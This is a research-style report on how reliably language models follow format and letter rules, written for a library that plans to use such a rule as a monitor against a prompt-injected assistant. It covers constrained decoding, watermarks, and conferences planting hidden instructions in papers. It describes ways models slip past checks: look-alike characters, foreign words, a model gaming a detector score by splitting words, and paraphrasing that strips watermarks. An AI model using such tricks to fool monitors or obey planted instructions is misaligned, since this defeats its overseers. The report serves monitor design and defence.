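| Kimi K2.5 | 48.6% | 29.8% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 47.8% | 24.1% |
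| Gemma 4 26B | 46.7% | 32.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37.0% | 28.5% |
| All seven pooled | 67.3% | 53.5% |

Every model did worse with character counts than with word counts. A model needs to know the length of each token to count characters, so token boundaries make this harder. But an exact character count is also a more precise target, because one extra five-letter word, with its space, makes the text six characters too long. Mao and Chen suggest that lack of practice is another cause. IFEval includes a program that checks word counts but none that checks exact character counts, so developers who train their models on IFEval's rules probably give them less practice with characters.

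Models can follow length instructions much more reliably if they write down a running count. Xie and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, asked models to write a countdown alongside the text. On one test, GPT-4.1's strict compliance with length instructions rose from below 30% to above 95%. The library would have to remove the countdown before sending a reply, but the experiment shows that a model with a low compliance rate under a plain prompt may be able to do better with a different one.

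### Letter-by-letter tasks with and without reasoning

A library might also consider a more complex rule, such as ending each reply with an encrypted code word. *SUBTOKENTEST* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) tested models on ten practical tasks that depend on individual characters. The table compares DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at length before answering, with its reasoning counterpart DeepSeek-R1 and with GPT-5, also a reasoning model. Figures are shares of exactly correct answers unless otherwise noted.

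| Task | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break text into keystrokes | 86% | 95% | 99% |
| Reconstruct text from keystrokes | 0% | 94% | 100% |
| Encode and decode Morse and Caesar ciphers | 30% | 43% | 40% |
| Convert DNA, RNA and protein sequences | 77% | 85% | 97% |
| Restore text with look-alike characters | 70% | 77% | 91% |
| Mask digits in phone and card numbers | 54% | 96% | 98% |
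| Draw a table with aligned columns (alignment rate) | 41% | 24% | 36% |
| Read the structure of a tree drawn in text | 78% | 95% | 96% |
| Read a Sokoban game map | 79% | 99% | 98% |
| Find diagonal lines on a Gomoku board | 30% | 81% | 94% |
| Find differences between two character pictures (F1) | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

(F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed differences and invented ones. The table has eleven rows because it separates the two keystroke tasks.)

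DeepSeek-R1 did better than DeepSeek-V3 on every task except drawing aligned tables, which requires the right number of spaces in every row. On ciphers, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 produced text about 96% similar to the correct answer, but fewer than half of their answers were exactly right. If the library's monitor required a perfectly encrypted code word, an intact model's small mistakes could set off many alarms.

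Reasoning models often write out the characters one by one, which uses many tokens. On the task of breaking text into keystrokes, DeepSeek-V3 used 21 tokens on average and DeepSeek-R1 used 2,102. More reasoning helped OpenAI's o4-mini, which found 42% of the diagonal Gomoku results correctly at its low reasoning setting and 97% at its high one. But a reasoning model with seven billion parameters did best on the biological sequences with about 2,048 tokens of reasoning, and got worse with more. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may be out of date, but the library would still need to measure its failure rate at the reasoning setting it uses.

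Reasoning models follow format instructions far less often in their written reasoning than in their answers, so a compliance rate measured in one does not apply to the other. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports compliance between 0.1% and 15.4% in the reasoning of the frontier models tested.

### When the prompt contains other rules

A format check rarely has the prompt to itself. The library's assistant may also have instructions about length, tone and the layout of opening hours. Vasileva found that the average pass rate for an individual rule fell steadily as the number of rules in the prompt, k, increased:

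average pass rate per rule ≈ 72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1).

With eight rules, the formula gives about 41%, but models met all eight only 5.7% of the time. The first figure is the relevant one for the library, because its monitor checks only one of the eight rules.

The decline depends heavily on the type of rule. Compliance with a ban on a word was 98% when it was the only rule and averaged 90% over all the prompts, which contained up to 12 rules. Compliance with a rule setting an exact number of paragraphs fell from 100% to 40%. For the library's kind of rule, which prescribes the first letters of successive sentences, it fell from 99% to 50%. Avoiding a word takes a simple decision at each step, while the other two rules require the model to keep track of its position in the answer. Two rules that a model follows equally often in a simple trial can therefore have very different compliance rates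 in a real system prompt.

Vasileva also asked three models to plan their answers first, which did not consistently increase the number of rules they could handle. Planning might still help with a particular rule, but the library should test it before relying on it.

Models also follow rules less reliably when the rules apply only to part of an answer. Mao and Chen nested constraints, for example by limiting the length of one field inside a larger structure. GPT-5.5 met all the constraints in 86.7% of prompts without nesting, but in only 49.3% of prompts with one level of nesting. A check that applies to the whole reply is probably safer than one that applies to the second sentence of a particular section.

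Models also have trouble following instructions in long conversations. In the conversation tests by Xu and colleagues, 14 models met 37.5% of individual constraints on average. The seven open models that were also tested on IFBench scored about half as well in these conversations as on IFBench. An assistant may therefore have a much lower baseline failure rate when answering single e-mails than in a long chat.

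### What compliance costs

A model can follow a rule and still give a worse answer. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues asked models 40 questions, such as how vaccines work, with no ban and under each of eight bans. Some bans prohibited a single punctuation mark or the word "the", and others prohibited lists or combined two bans. Two OpenAI models compared the constrained and unconstrained answers side by side.

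The bans lowered the comprehensiveness scores of three small open models by 14% to 48% on average, depending on the model and the judge. In 1,920 comparisons, the judges rated the unconstrained answer more comprehensive in 77% to almost 100% of cases. The commercial model GPT-4o-mini lost 31% on average and 42% under the comma ban, and its answers shrank from 472 words to 216 on average across the bans. The study did not test the leading models of 2026, whose scores may fall less.

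Losing comprehensiveness matters less when a visitor only wants to know when the reading room closes. The 40 questions called for long explanations, where a short answer leaves out more. But staff who read only the constrained replies could easily overlook the loss. When a judge scored Llama's answers one at a time, the average drop was only 3.5%, compared with 23.4% when the same judge saw both versions.

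The models could write longer answers under the same bans. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues let them answer freely and then rewrite the result without commas or without "the". Llama kept 96% of the original length this way, compared with 49% when it had to follow the ban from the start, and Qwen kept 59%, compared with 13%. The library could use the same two steps, but every reply would need a second run.

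Training a model to follow format instructions can also make its answers worse. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* rewarded a model with eight billion parameters for satisfying format constraints, which raised its IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Models trained this way tended to prioritize the constraint over the task. That would reduce false alarms, but a visitor may prefer a more useful answer even if its initials are wrong.

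### The best current figures

The table gives the best recent figure in these studies for each kind of rule. Where a study does not report results for a rule by model, the figure is an average over many models, and a leading model may do better. Vasileva's figures are for prompts with only one rule. The letter-count row uses the ratio of vowels to consonants, the closest available measure. The tests use different prompts and scoring, so small differences between rows mean little.

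| Constraint type | Best figure | Model | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying required words | 98% | Average of 15 models | August 2026 | Vasileva |
| Layout: bullet list | 99% | Average of 15 models | August 2026 | Vasileva |
| Casing | 93% | Qwen2.5 7B after special training | 2025 | *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* |
| Banned punctuation: commas | 99% | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2026 | Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues |
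| Banned letter | 47% | Average of 15 models | August 2026 | Vasileva |
| Letter counts: vowel-to-consonant ratio | 81% | Average of 15 models | August 2026 | Vasileva |
| Exact length in words | 97% | GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | Mao and Chen |
| Exact length in characters | 90% | GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | Mao and Chen |

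## Forcing the format during generation

The library could use constrained decoding to enforce the letters C, E, D, A and R instead of asking the assistant for them. With this method, the generation software blocks tokens that would break the required format at each step. Programmers mostly use it for output that another program has to read, such as JSON, a common data format that puts named fields inside curly brackets. One missing bracket can make a whole JSON answer unusable.

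### One step with five tokens

As Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025) explain in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, a constrained decoder needs a checker that follows the text as it grows. For a simple rule, the checker can be an automaton, which is a fixed set of states with a transition for each character that may come next. JSON allows brackets within brackets, so it needs a grammar (rules for building larger pieces out of smaller ones) and a parser that tracks open brackets. Before each choice, the checker marks a token as legal if the text could still satisfy the rule after adding it. The software sets the raw scores of all other tokens to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a probability of zero. The probabilities of the legal tokens are scaled up to total 1.

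The library's checker would track the position in CEDAR and whether a new sentence is starting. Suppose the assistant has just finished its E sentence and has a vocabulary of only five tokens, to keep the numbers small.

| Token | Model's probability | Legal? | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.62 | no | 0 |
| We | 0.18 | no | 0 |
| During | 0.12 | yes | 0.60 |
| Daily | 0.06 | yes | 0.30 |
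| D | 0.02 | yes | 0.10 |

The legal tokens had a total probability of 0.20, so the software divides each of them by 0.20. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call this total the feasible mass, α. A legal token with probability p gets the new probability

q = p / α.

The quantity log(1/α), where α is the probability the model gave to legal tokens, measures how far the mask moves the model from its original distribution. It is 0 if every token the model could have picked was legal. In the example it is about 1.6, because the model would have picked an illegal token four times out of five, even though "During" remains twice as likely as "Daily".

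### Rules about characters, choices among tokens

The format rule applies to characters, but the model chooses tokens, and token boundaries often don't line up with the boundaries in the format. Park and colleagues illustrate this with a toy language that alternates between two kinds of block, an "a" followed by b's and an "a" followed by c's. The vocabulary contains the tokens "a", "b", "c", "ab", "ac" and "aba". The token "aba" finishes the first block and starts the second, so a checker that required every token to fit inside one block would wrongly forbid it. A correct checker has to allow "aba" and record that only a "c" can come next.

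Real vocabularies contain such tokens too. For example, the SmolLM2 vocabulary has a token that joins the keyword "module" to the space after it (*Cross-Dialect Generalization Without Retraining*, 2026). *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) found that about a quarter of word boundaries in Chinese text fall inside a token, with both the Llama 3 and Hunyuan tokenizers. Park and colleagues handle the problem by working out in advance which grammar pieces each token can span. They also found existing tools that masked valid tokens, so a faulty checker can rule out a good answer.

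Masking can also lead a model into tokenizations that it rarely or never saw in training. In *Grammar-as-a-Drafter*, Zhang and Arora (2026) describe a case in which the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B had to write JSON with fixed indentation. After the opening bracket, the tokenizer would normally begin the required indentation with a three-space token. The model gave a single space a raw score of 16.88 and the three-space token 16.63, which makes the single space about 28% more probable. Greedy decoding picked the single space, and the model continued with short tokens, writing "house" as "h", "ous" and "e" and using about 40% more tokens overall. On other serving software, slightly different arithmetic led the same model to write the ordinary tokens. Both outputs were valid, but a monitor that treated unusual tokens as a sign of tampering would have flagged the first, even though nobody had tampered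 with the model.

This may be uncommon in larger models. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) had Qwen3-8B choose from lists of 500 to 5,000 labels. In all 400 samples, the model produced the same tokens whether the software allowed every tokenization or only the canonical one. Instruction-tuned models also handle unusual tokenizations fairly well, as Zheng and colleagues found.

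### How single steps distort whole answers

A mask that is exact at every step can still give the wrong distribution over complete answers. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a model that writes two letters, each A or B with equal probability. The four answers AA, AB, BA and BB each have a probability of 25%. If a rule forbids AA, the other three should each have a probability of one third.

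With masking, the first letter is still A half the time, because A on its own breaks no rule. After an A, the mask allows only B, so AB comes out 50% of the time, and BA and BB 25% each. The distortion gets worse if the model hardly ever writes B after A. If the probability of that step is 0.0001, AB should make up about one in 10,000 legal answers, but masking still produces it half the time.

In general, masking divides the original probability of a legal answer by the feasible mass at every step on the way to it:

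P(answer with masking) = P(answer) / (α₁ × α₂ × … × α_T).

Answers that pass through steps with a low feasible mass gain the most probability, because the software keeps what the model has already written even if almost every natural continuation is illegal. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) points out that to avoid this, the software would have to weight each token by the probability that the model goes on to complete a legal answer. Computing that probability exactly would mean considering every possible continuation.

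### What enforcement costs in accuracy

The choice of format matters even when the software guarantees that the output follows it. In *Lost in Space*, Hamilton and Mimno (2025) tested a small and a large model from each of four families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Phi 3. Two of the four benchmarks cover how similar two texts are in meaning, one covers whether two questions are duplicates, and one covers toxic language. A mask restricted each answer to one of five formats. The table shows the average rank correlation with human judgements, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

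| Format | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Real number from 0 to 1 | 0.507 | 0.497 |
| Five-point agreement scale | 0.312 | 0.325 |
| Percentage | 0.296 | 0.306 |
| Binary | 0.266 | 0.302 |
| Integer | 0.197 | 0.274 |

Some of the gap has nothing to do with tokens, because a binary answer cannot express degrees of similarity. But a percentage can, and it did far worse than a real number. Writing numbers as words instead of digits also lowered the correlation in all four families. Even adding a leading space to the permitted digit tokens changed Llama 3.1 8B's answer when it rated the similarity of "train" and "underground" from 1 to 5. The leading space generally improved performance by 5% to 10%, though it made little difference for the Phi models. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that models handle tokens with a leading space better because those tokens are more common in the training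 data.

The study compares enforced formats with each other, so it does not show how much enforcement itself reduces performance. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) first only asked for a format and then also enforced it, so that they could measure the two effects separately. Across six open models on mathematics, science and logic problems, asking lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcement lowered it by another 1.6. Three newer commercial models lost almost no accuracy when only asked, but one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, lost 15.9 points on average under enforcement, and 59.4 on mathematics problems with answers in XML. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes the loss mainly to enforcement, which lowered performance by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B but 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B.

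In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) argue that enforcement does no harm in a fair comparison. The feasible mass is never more than 1, so by the formula above, masking can only raise the probability of a correct answer that the rule permits. In their tests on eleven open models, enforcement matched or beat free generation when both used the same prompt and expected format.

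Their proof holds only if any reasoning before the answer stays the same, which is often not the case. Reddy and colleagues give the example of a model asked to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and return only a JSON object containing the answer. With the mask on from the first token, the model could not write out its working and answered 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. When it first wrote a free draft and then produced the JSON with the draft in its context, it correctly answered 14. Across six models and four datasets, drafting first raised average accuracy from 32.9% to 43.5%. An operator who enforces a format should therefore let the model reason before the mask applies, and should test the specific model, because the harm varies so much.

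### Enforced letter bans

Vasileva found that models merely told to avoid a letter do so less than half the time. Software can enforce the ban exactly by blocking every token that contains the letter. Roush, Basu and colleagues (2023) built a writing assistant with such a filter, described in *Most Language Models can be Poets too*. To test it, they compiled a dataset of book-length English works without "e": Ernest Vincent Wright's *Gadsby*, Georges Perec's *A Void*, and Christian Bök's *Eunoia* minus the chapter that uses "e" as its only vowel. The filter reduced the rate at which GPT-2 broke the ban to zero, compared with 28.2% without the filter or further training and 0.3% after 20 training passes through the books.

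Roush and colleagues also saw the filtered models produce gibberish, repetition and profanity, which became more likely as the filter removed more of the probable tokens. Their method treats every token as a complete word, which works for banning a letter but not for enforcing rules about word length or syllables.

Approximately Aligned Decoding is designed to enforce the ban without producing gibberish. The model generates text without constraints until it produces a banned sequence. The software then sets that sequence's probability to zero and goes back over the tokens already written, in order. It keeps each token with a probability equal to the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, capped at 1. It draws a replacement for the first token it rejects, and the model continues from there.

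In the two-letter example, removing AA lowers the probability of starting with A from 1/2 to 1/3. After an illegal AA, the software therefore keeps the first A two times out of three and otherwise starts again with B. Overall, it produces AB about 42% of the time, compared with 50% under masking and an ideal of 33%. It misses the ideal because it corrects the distribution only after encountering an illegal sequence.

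Melcer and colleagues tested it with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on 25 prompts. Each prompt paired one of five tasks, such as describing elephants or explaining how to tie a tie, with a ban on one of the five vowels. They compared it with free generation, ordinary masking and ASAp, an earlier method that restarts the whole answer after every error. ASAp approaches the ideal distribution but can take a very long time. Four AI researchers rated the answers for quality and for whether they respected the intent of the ban. Any answer containing the banned letter automatically got the lowest score for intent.

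| Method | Quality (1–5) | Respect for intent (1–3) | Model runs per token of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free generation | 4.68 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Masking | 3.56 | 2.32 | 1.0 |
| ASAp | 1.72 | 2.36 | 321.0 |
| Approximately Aligned Decoding | 4.52 | 2.84 | 4.2 |

ASAp often reached the limit of 2,000 model runs after generating only a few words. When the task was to explain how to tie a tie without using the letter "i", its entire output was "To create". Approximately Aligned Decoding came close to the quality of free generation, with about four times the computation.

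The masked answers contain none of the banned letters, but in many of them the model got around the rule. In a history of artificial intelligence without "a", scientists were "investiging" their subject, evidently because the model had started writing "investigating" before the mask blocked the rest. The same answer spells Marvin Minsky's name with a Cyrillic letter that looks like "a". When "u" was banned, the model wrote "computer science" in Russian. Elsewhere it added accents ("Moná Licá"), dropped letters ("villagrs") or replaced them ("unches" for inches). A program that searches only for the plain letter would pass all of these answers.

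The test was small, with one older model and one rater per answer. Approximately Aligned Decoding also produced strange substitutions. In a critique of the Mona Lisa written without the letter "a", it changed the painter's first name to "Léonifor".

### When a token ends inside a character

Enforcement can also go wrong on symbols, emoji and letters outside the English alphabet. Byte-level BPE can split a character between tokens, so the symbol ∀ may consist of one token with its first two bytes and another with its third. After the first token, the model will usually pick the second, but it may pick a different one or reach its length limit. The output is then invalid in UTF-8, the standard scheme for storing characters as bytes. Firestone and colleagues prove that any vocabulary containing such partial characters can produce invalid text. This includes vocabularies like Gemma's, which use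 single-byte tokens only as a fallback for rare characters.

A program reading invalid text can stop with an error, drop the bad bytes or put a replacement character (�) in their place. A checker that works in whole characters can fail even when the model's output is correct, because the first token of ∀ holds only part of the character and matches nothing in the checker's rules. SynCode 0.2.0, a constrained decoding tool, crashed on all 100 examples of a task that required a single emoji, but on none after Firestone and colleagues rewrote its rules in terms of bytes.

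A monitor that reads replies as they arrive can have the same problem. If the library required every reply to end with ∀, and its monitor converted each token to text separately, the monitor would get replacement characters instead of ∀ and raise an alarm on a correct reply. The monitor should join the tokens' bytes before converting them to text.

### What a forced format tells a monitor

If the software forces the first letters of every reply's sentences to spell CEDAR, a hijacked assistant's replies will spell it too, even when they give away other visitors' addresses. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) states that such guarantees concern what the decoder can emit, "not what the model prefers". Intact and hijacked models pass the check equally often, so a pass is no evidence of whether a model has been hijacked.

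A failed check would still be informative, but mainly about the software. Enforcement may be switched off or faulty, someone may have edited the reply afterwards, or the reply may have come from a different system that does not enforce the rule. A planted instruction does not normally change the generation software, so the check would miss the attack the library is worried about.

The library can have both a guaranteed format and an informative check if it uses a separate rule for each. For example, the software could enforce a JSON layout with one field for the reply and another for the visitor's reference number, but leave the first letters of the sentences to the model. The staff would then need to measure the baseline failure rate with the JSON mask on, because the mask may change how the model writes.

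If the library runs the model on its own computers, it could also enforce the letters and record the feasible mass before each mask. A value of 0.20 at the start of the third sentence would show that the model was about to miss the D, even though the finished reply has one. But an intact model may also have a low feasible mass when D is an awkward way to start the sentence, so the library would have to measure how often this happens before using the value as an alarm.

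## Watermarks that depend on letters, words or tokens

The library's monitor requires all five letters, but other detectors give credit for partial matches. Most of these detectors come from research on watermarks, which are patterns in a text that a program can recognise but readers usually overlook. An in-context watermark is one that someone asks for in the model's prompt, so the CEDAR rule is a small example. Researchers mostly want such watermarks so they can tell whether a model wrote a text, but their experiments also measure how well models follow rules about letters, words and tokens.

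### Four patterns that a prompt can request

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried four watermark patterns in *In-Context Watermarks for Large Language Models*. In the simplest, the model adds a zero-width space, an invisible character, after every word. With preferred initials, the model favours words that begin with letters from a random half of the alphabet. With preferred words, it uses as many words as it can from a list of 2,171 verbs, adjectives and adverbs. With an acrostic, the first letters of its sentences spell a secret string, although the prompt lets the model skip a letter that would make a sentence awkward.

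They tested two now-outdated OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini, on 300-word texts. With the threshold set to flag 1% of human texts by mistake, the detector caught 0.6% of GPT-4o-mini's texts with preferred initials, which is no better than chance, and 99.0% of o3-mini's. For acrostics it caught 3.6% and 100%, and for preferred words 32.0% and 93.0%. It caught every text with zero-width spaces from both models, since inserting the same character repeatedly requires no knowledge of spelling.

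However, paraphrasing removes all zero-width spaces, and some platforms strip them from pasted text. Some models can also detect this kind of watermark. In *Security and Detectability Analysis of Unicode Text Watermarking Methods*, Hellmeier (2025) marked a dummy text with ten methods that use invisible or look-alike characters, then asked six models whether each version contained a watermark. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly every time, including for the unmarked original. No model could extract the complete hidden message when told only which method Hellmeier had used.

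### Turning matches into a score

For preferred initials, the detector counts how many words begin with a preferred letter and compares the count with what it would expect in ordinary text. If the text has n words, X of them match, and a word in ordinary text matches with probability p₀, the score is

z = (X − n p₀) / √(n p₀ (1 − p₀)).

The numerator is the number of matches minus the expected number, and the denominator is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the count varies by chance. Suppose the preferred letters begin 30% of the words in ordinary text, and 120 words of a 300-word text match. The expected number is 90 and the standard deviation is √63, or about 7.9, so z is 30 / 7.9, or about 3.8. If words were independent of each other, roughly one ordinary text in 10,000 would score that high. A threshold of about z = 2.33 would flag 1% of ordinary texts, and this text would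 reach it with 109 matches.

Short texts give much weaker scores. In a 60-word reply with the same share of matches, 24 words match instead of the expected 18, and z is only 1.7. The model has followed the instruction just as well, but the detector misses the watermark. Many of the library's replies are no longer than this.

Words in a real text are not independent. For example, a reply about the reading room keeps repeating "reading" and "room". ICWBench, a test that Liu, Chen and colleagues published in August 2026, reduces this problem by counting each distinct token only once, but the ordinary answers in their training data still had an average z of −2.06 for preferred initials, where the formula predicts 0. A threshold taken from a statistical table may therefore be wrong, and it is safer to set one by scoring ordinary answers from the same model. ICWBench does this and reports TPR@1%FPR,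 the share of marked texts the detector catches at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked ones.

An acrostic needs a different count because the order of the letters matters. ICWBench uses the longest series of letters that occurs in the same order in both the secret string and the sentence initials. If the secret string is CEDAR and the library's assistant begins its sentences with C, E, T, A and R, that series is C, E, A, R, so the count is four. The detector then shuffles the reply's initials many times to estimate the count expected by chance. The shuffled versions average 2.4 letters in order, with a standard deviation of 0.64, so z is about 2.5, compared with 3.1 for a reply whose initials spell CEDAR exactly.

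The monitor would reject C, E, T, A, R, while a detector with a threshold of 2.33 would accept it. But z is misleading with so few letters, because one shuffle in 24 puts C, E, A and R in the right order. A score of 2.5 is therefore much weaker evidence here than for a count of 300 words. ICWBench uses longer strings, of 18 letters.

### How well 14 models followed the instructions

Liu, Chen and colleagues gave each model 500 questions that call for long answers, once with each of three watermark instructions and once with none. The acrostic instruction lets the model start a sentence with the wrong letter if the right one would harm the answer, and skip a letter after three misses. The preferred-initials instruction lists 13 letters to favour and 13 to avoid. The preferred-tokens instruction lists a random fifth of the English tokens in a vocabulary (about 17,700 tokens for Qwen3), and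 the model is to use as many of them as it can without harming the text. The table gives the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate (TPR@1%FPR).

| Model | Acrostic | Preferred initials | Preferred tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100.0% | 100.0% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 95.8% | 4.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 2.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.3% | 94.8% | 1.1% |
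| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.4% | 64.2% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 54.9% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 55.1% | 5.9% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 82.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.2% | 26.0% | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.5% | 27.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.7% | 25.2% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.8% | 16.6% | 2.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 98.5% | 1.5% | 1.0% |

With 500 ordinary answers per model, a 1% threshold depends on the five or so that happen to score highest, so differences of a few points mean little. The rates also don't measure perfect compliance, because partial matches count.

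Gemini 3 Pro's perfect detection score for preferred initials came with a loss of quality. Liu, Chen and colleagues measured quality partly by perplexity, which rises as a text becomes less predictable to another language model. Gemini's perplexity rose from 4.33 to 67.61, and GPT-4o-mini gave its answers an average score of 3.94 out of 5, the lowest of all the models. Gemini apparently chose words for their first letters even where they fitted badly. Claude Opus 4.5 was almost as easy to detect, at 98.3%, but had a perplexity of 7.04 and an average score of 4.92. A strong signal therefore doesn't require bad writing, but the detection rate alone doesn't show whether following the rule made a model's answers worse.

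Acrostics did little harm in any model, with average scores between 4.71 and 4.97. They restrict only the first word of each sentence.

### Does tokenization explain the failures?

Most models produced detectable acrostics, but none got above 12% with preferred tokens. This is nearly the reverse of what we would expect if models failed at these tasks mainly because they read tokens instead of letters. In that case, acrostics and preferred initials should be hard and preferred tokens should be easy.

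Acrostics and preferred initials both depend on the first letters of words, yet GPT-OSS-20B's detection rate was 98.5% for acrostics and 1.5% for preferred initials. GPT-5.4 had a similar but smaller gap. Both models can evidently identify the first letters of many words and use them when choosing a word. But preferring initials affects every word of the answer, and the prompt presents it as a preference to balance against clarity and accuracy, so a model that gives it little weight will look as if it cannot spell. The detector also needs a shift across hundreds of words to recognise preferred initials, while it can recognise an acrostic from a modest number of sentences in the right order.

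Qwen3-235B's acrostics were detectable 93.7% of the time, compared with 24.5% for Qwen3-14B's. Models of one family normally share a tokenizer, so size or training probably accounts for most of that difference.

The failure with preferred tokens may be partly due to the length of the list. When Liu, Zhao and colleagues lengthened their list of whole words from 2,171 to 6,514, o3-mini's detection rate fell from 93.0% to 69.0%. But length is not the only problem. In a preliminary test, they asked a model to prefer a fifth of the English tokens in Llama 2's 32,000-token vocabulary. That list had at most 6,400 entries, fewer than the longest list of words. They then measured how often the detector ranked a marked text above an unmarked one, which guessing would do in 50% of pairs. It did so in 59.6% of pairs with the token list and 98.3% with the longest list of words.

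Tokenization matters for watermarks based on word fragments, which are hard for a model to use deliberately. For example, a model with GPT-2's tokenizer that was told to use "hing" more often would have to identify the words, like "Thing", that its tokenizer splits just before those letters. The prompt shows the fragment only as text, which the tokenizer may split differently when it stands alone. The model may therefore be unable to follow the instruction, even though it reads and writes in tokens.

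Training provides the strongest evidence that tokenization does not make these tasks impossible. Liu, Chen and colleagues used two copies of Qwen3-14B, a teacher and a student. The teacher received only the question, and while it wrote, software raised the raw scores of tokens that fitted the rule. For preferred initials, the software added 3.0 to the score of every token that began a word with a preferred letter, which multiplies the token's weight by about 20. The student received the question and the watermark instruction, and learned to match the teacher's probabilities at each step. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the student for high detector scores.

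| Qwen3-14B | Acrostic | Preferred initials | Preferred tokens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| After training | 98.5% | 99.6% | 94.1% | 97.4% |

The tokenizer stayed the same. GPT-OSS-20B's average rose from 33.7% to 96.8% with the same method, and both models' quality scores barely changed. The tests used letters, strings and token lists that did not appear in training, so the models had not simply memorised particular marks. The trained Qwen model also worked with reworded instructions and with questions about medicine and finance.

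Tokenization may still have contributed to the original failures. The software that guided the teacher contained a table of the first letter of every token in the vocabulary, which Boman argues a model could learn. Training may have taught the student more of this table or taught it to use what it had already learned, and the experiment cannot separate the two. But it does show that the tokenizer doesn't limit a model to the low rate it has before training.

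Rewarding the detector's score without the teacher raised Qwen3-14B's acrostic detection rate to 99.4%, but the model split words and added unnatural formatting so that the right letters appeared at what the detector treated as sentence starts. The library's monitor could have the same flaw if it treats every line break as the start of a sentence.

Editing also weakens these marks. After another language model paraphrased the trained Qwen's answers once, 39% of the acrostics and 55% of the token patterns fell below the detection threshold. If library staff revise replies before sending them, the monitor should check the assistant's original version.

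### Hidden instructions at two conferences

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used a simpler in-context watermark in 2026 to enforce its rules on peer review. Some reviewers had agreed not to use language models. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the organisers compiled 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each submitted paper. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF for any language model reading it to include both phrases in its review. A reviewer who gave the PDF to a chatbot and copied its answer would submit a review containing both phrases.

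The organisers found 795 such reviews, about 1% of all reviews, by 506 reviewers who had agreed to use no language models. For 51 of these reviewers, more than half of their reviews were of this kind. The conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because the reviewer designated for the paper had broken the rule.

A given pair of phrases had less than a one in ten billion chance of being drawn for a paper. Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review by a reviewer under the strict policy at 0.0001. That figure covers accidental matches, but a reviewer might also quote the phrases to report the hidden instruction, so a person checked every flagged review.

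Tokenization is a minor obstacle here, because the model only has to copy phrases from its input. But in the organisers' tests, most models followed the hidden instruction only somewhat more than 80% of the time, and the rate may depend on how a model reads the PDF. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and reported better results. Its models included a made-up citation, as instructed, in 98.6% of the reviews they wrote, and more than 94% of marked reviews kept the mark after another model paraphrased them.

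Agarwal and colleagues say openly that the check is easy to evade, especially since it was public knowledge for almost the entire review period. A reviewer could remove the instruction or rewrite the text. They expect to have caught mainly the most careless cases, in which somebody pasted a chatbot's answer directly into the form. The 795 reviews are therefore a minimum, and a review without the phrases could still come from a model. (The library reasons in the other direction, since it treats a missing pattern as the warning sign.)

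NeurIPS, another large AI conference, also hid instructions in papers that year. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the phrases included "The claims of the paper", which a human reviewer could easily write unprompted. One such phrase is much weaker evidence of AI use than two phrases chosen at random from a list of 170,000. One reviewer saw the instructions after converting a paper to Word, assumed its authors had planted them to influence the review, and at first rejected the paper.

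Both conferences relied on models obeying instructions planted in documents, which is the weakness the library wants to detect. A model trained to ignore such instructions would leave out the phrases, even if it wrote the whole review. The library's CEDAR rule doesn't have this problem, because it comes from the operator's instructions.

### Watermarks that need no obedience

A sampling watermark is a pattern that the generation software adds to text by influencing the choice of tokens. The model receives no instruction to produce the pattern and needs no information about it. Some of the largest providers now use such watermarks. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) announced in August that future Claude models would have one, to comply with the European Union's AI Act. Anthropic's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind developed and uses in Gemini.

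At many points in a text, several continuations would work. After "The weather today was cold and", the next word could be "overcast" or "grey", and the software normally chooses at random. The watermark makes this choice depend on a secret key and the preceding few words. Someone with the key can later check whether a text contains the choices the key would have favoured. Anthropic explains this in terms of words, but the software scores candidate tokens using the preceding tokens, as the machine-learning writer Raschka points out.

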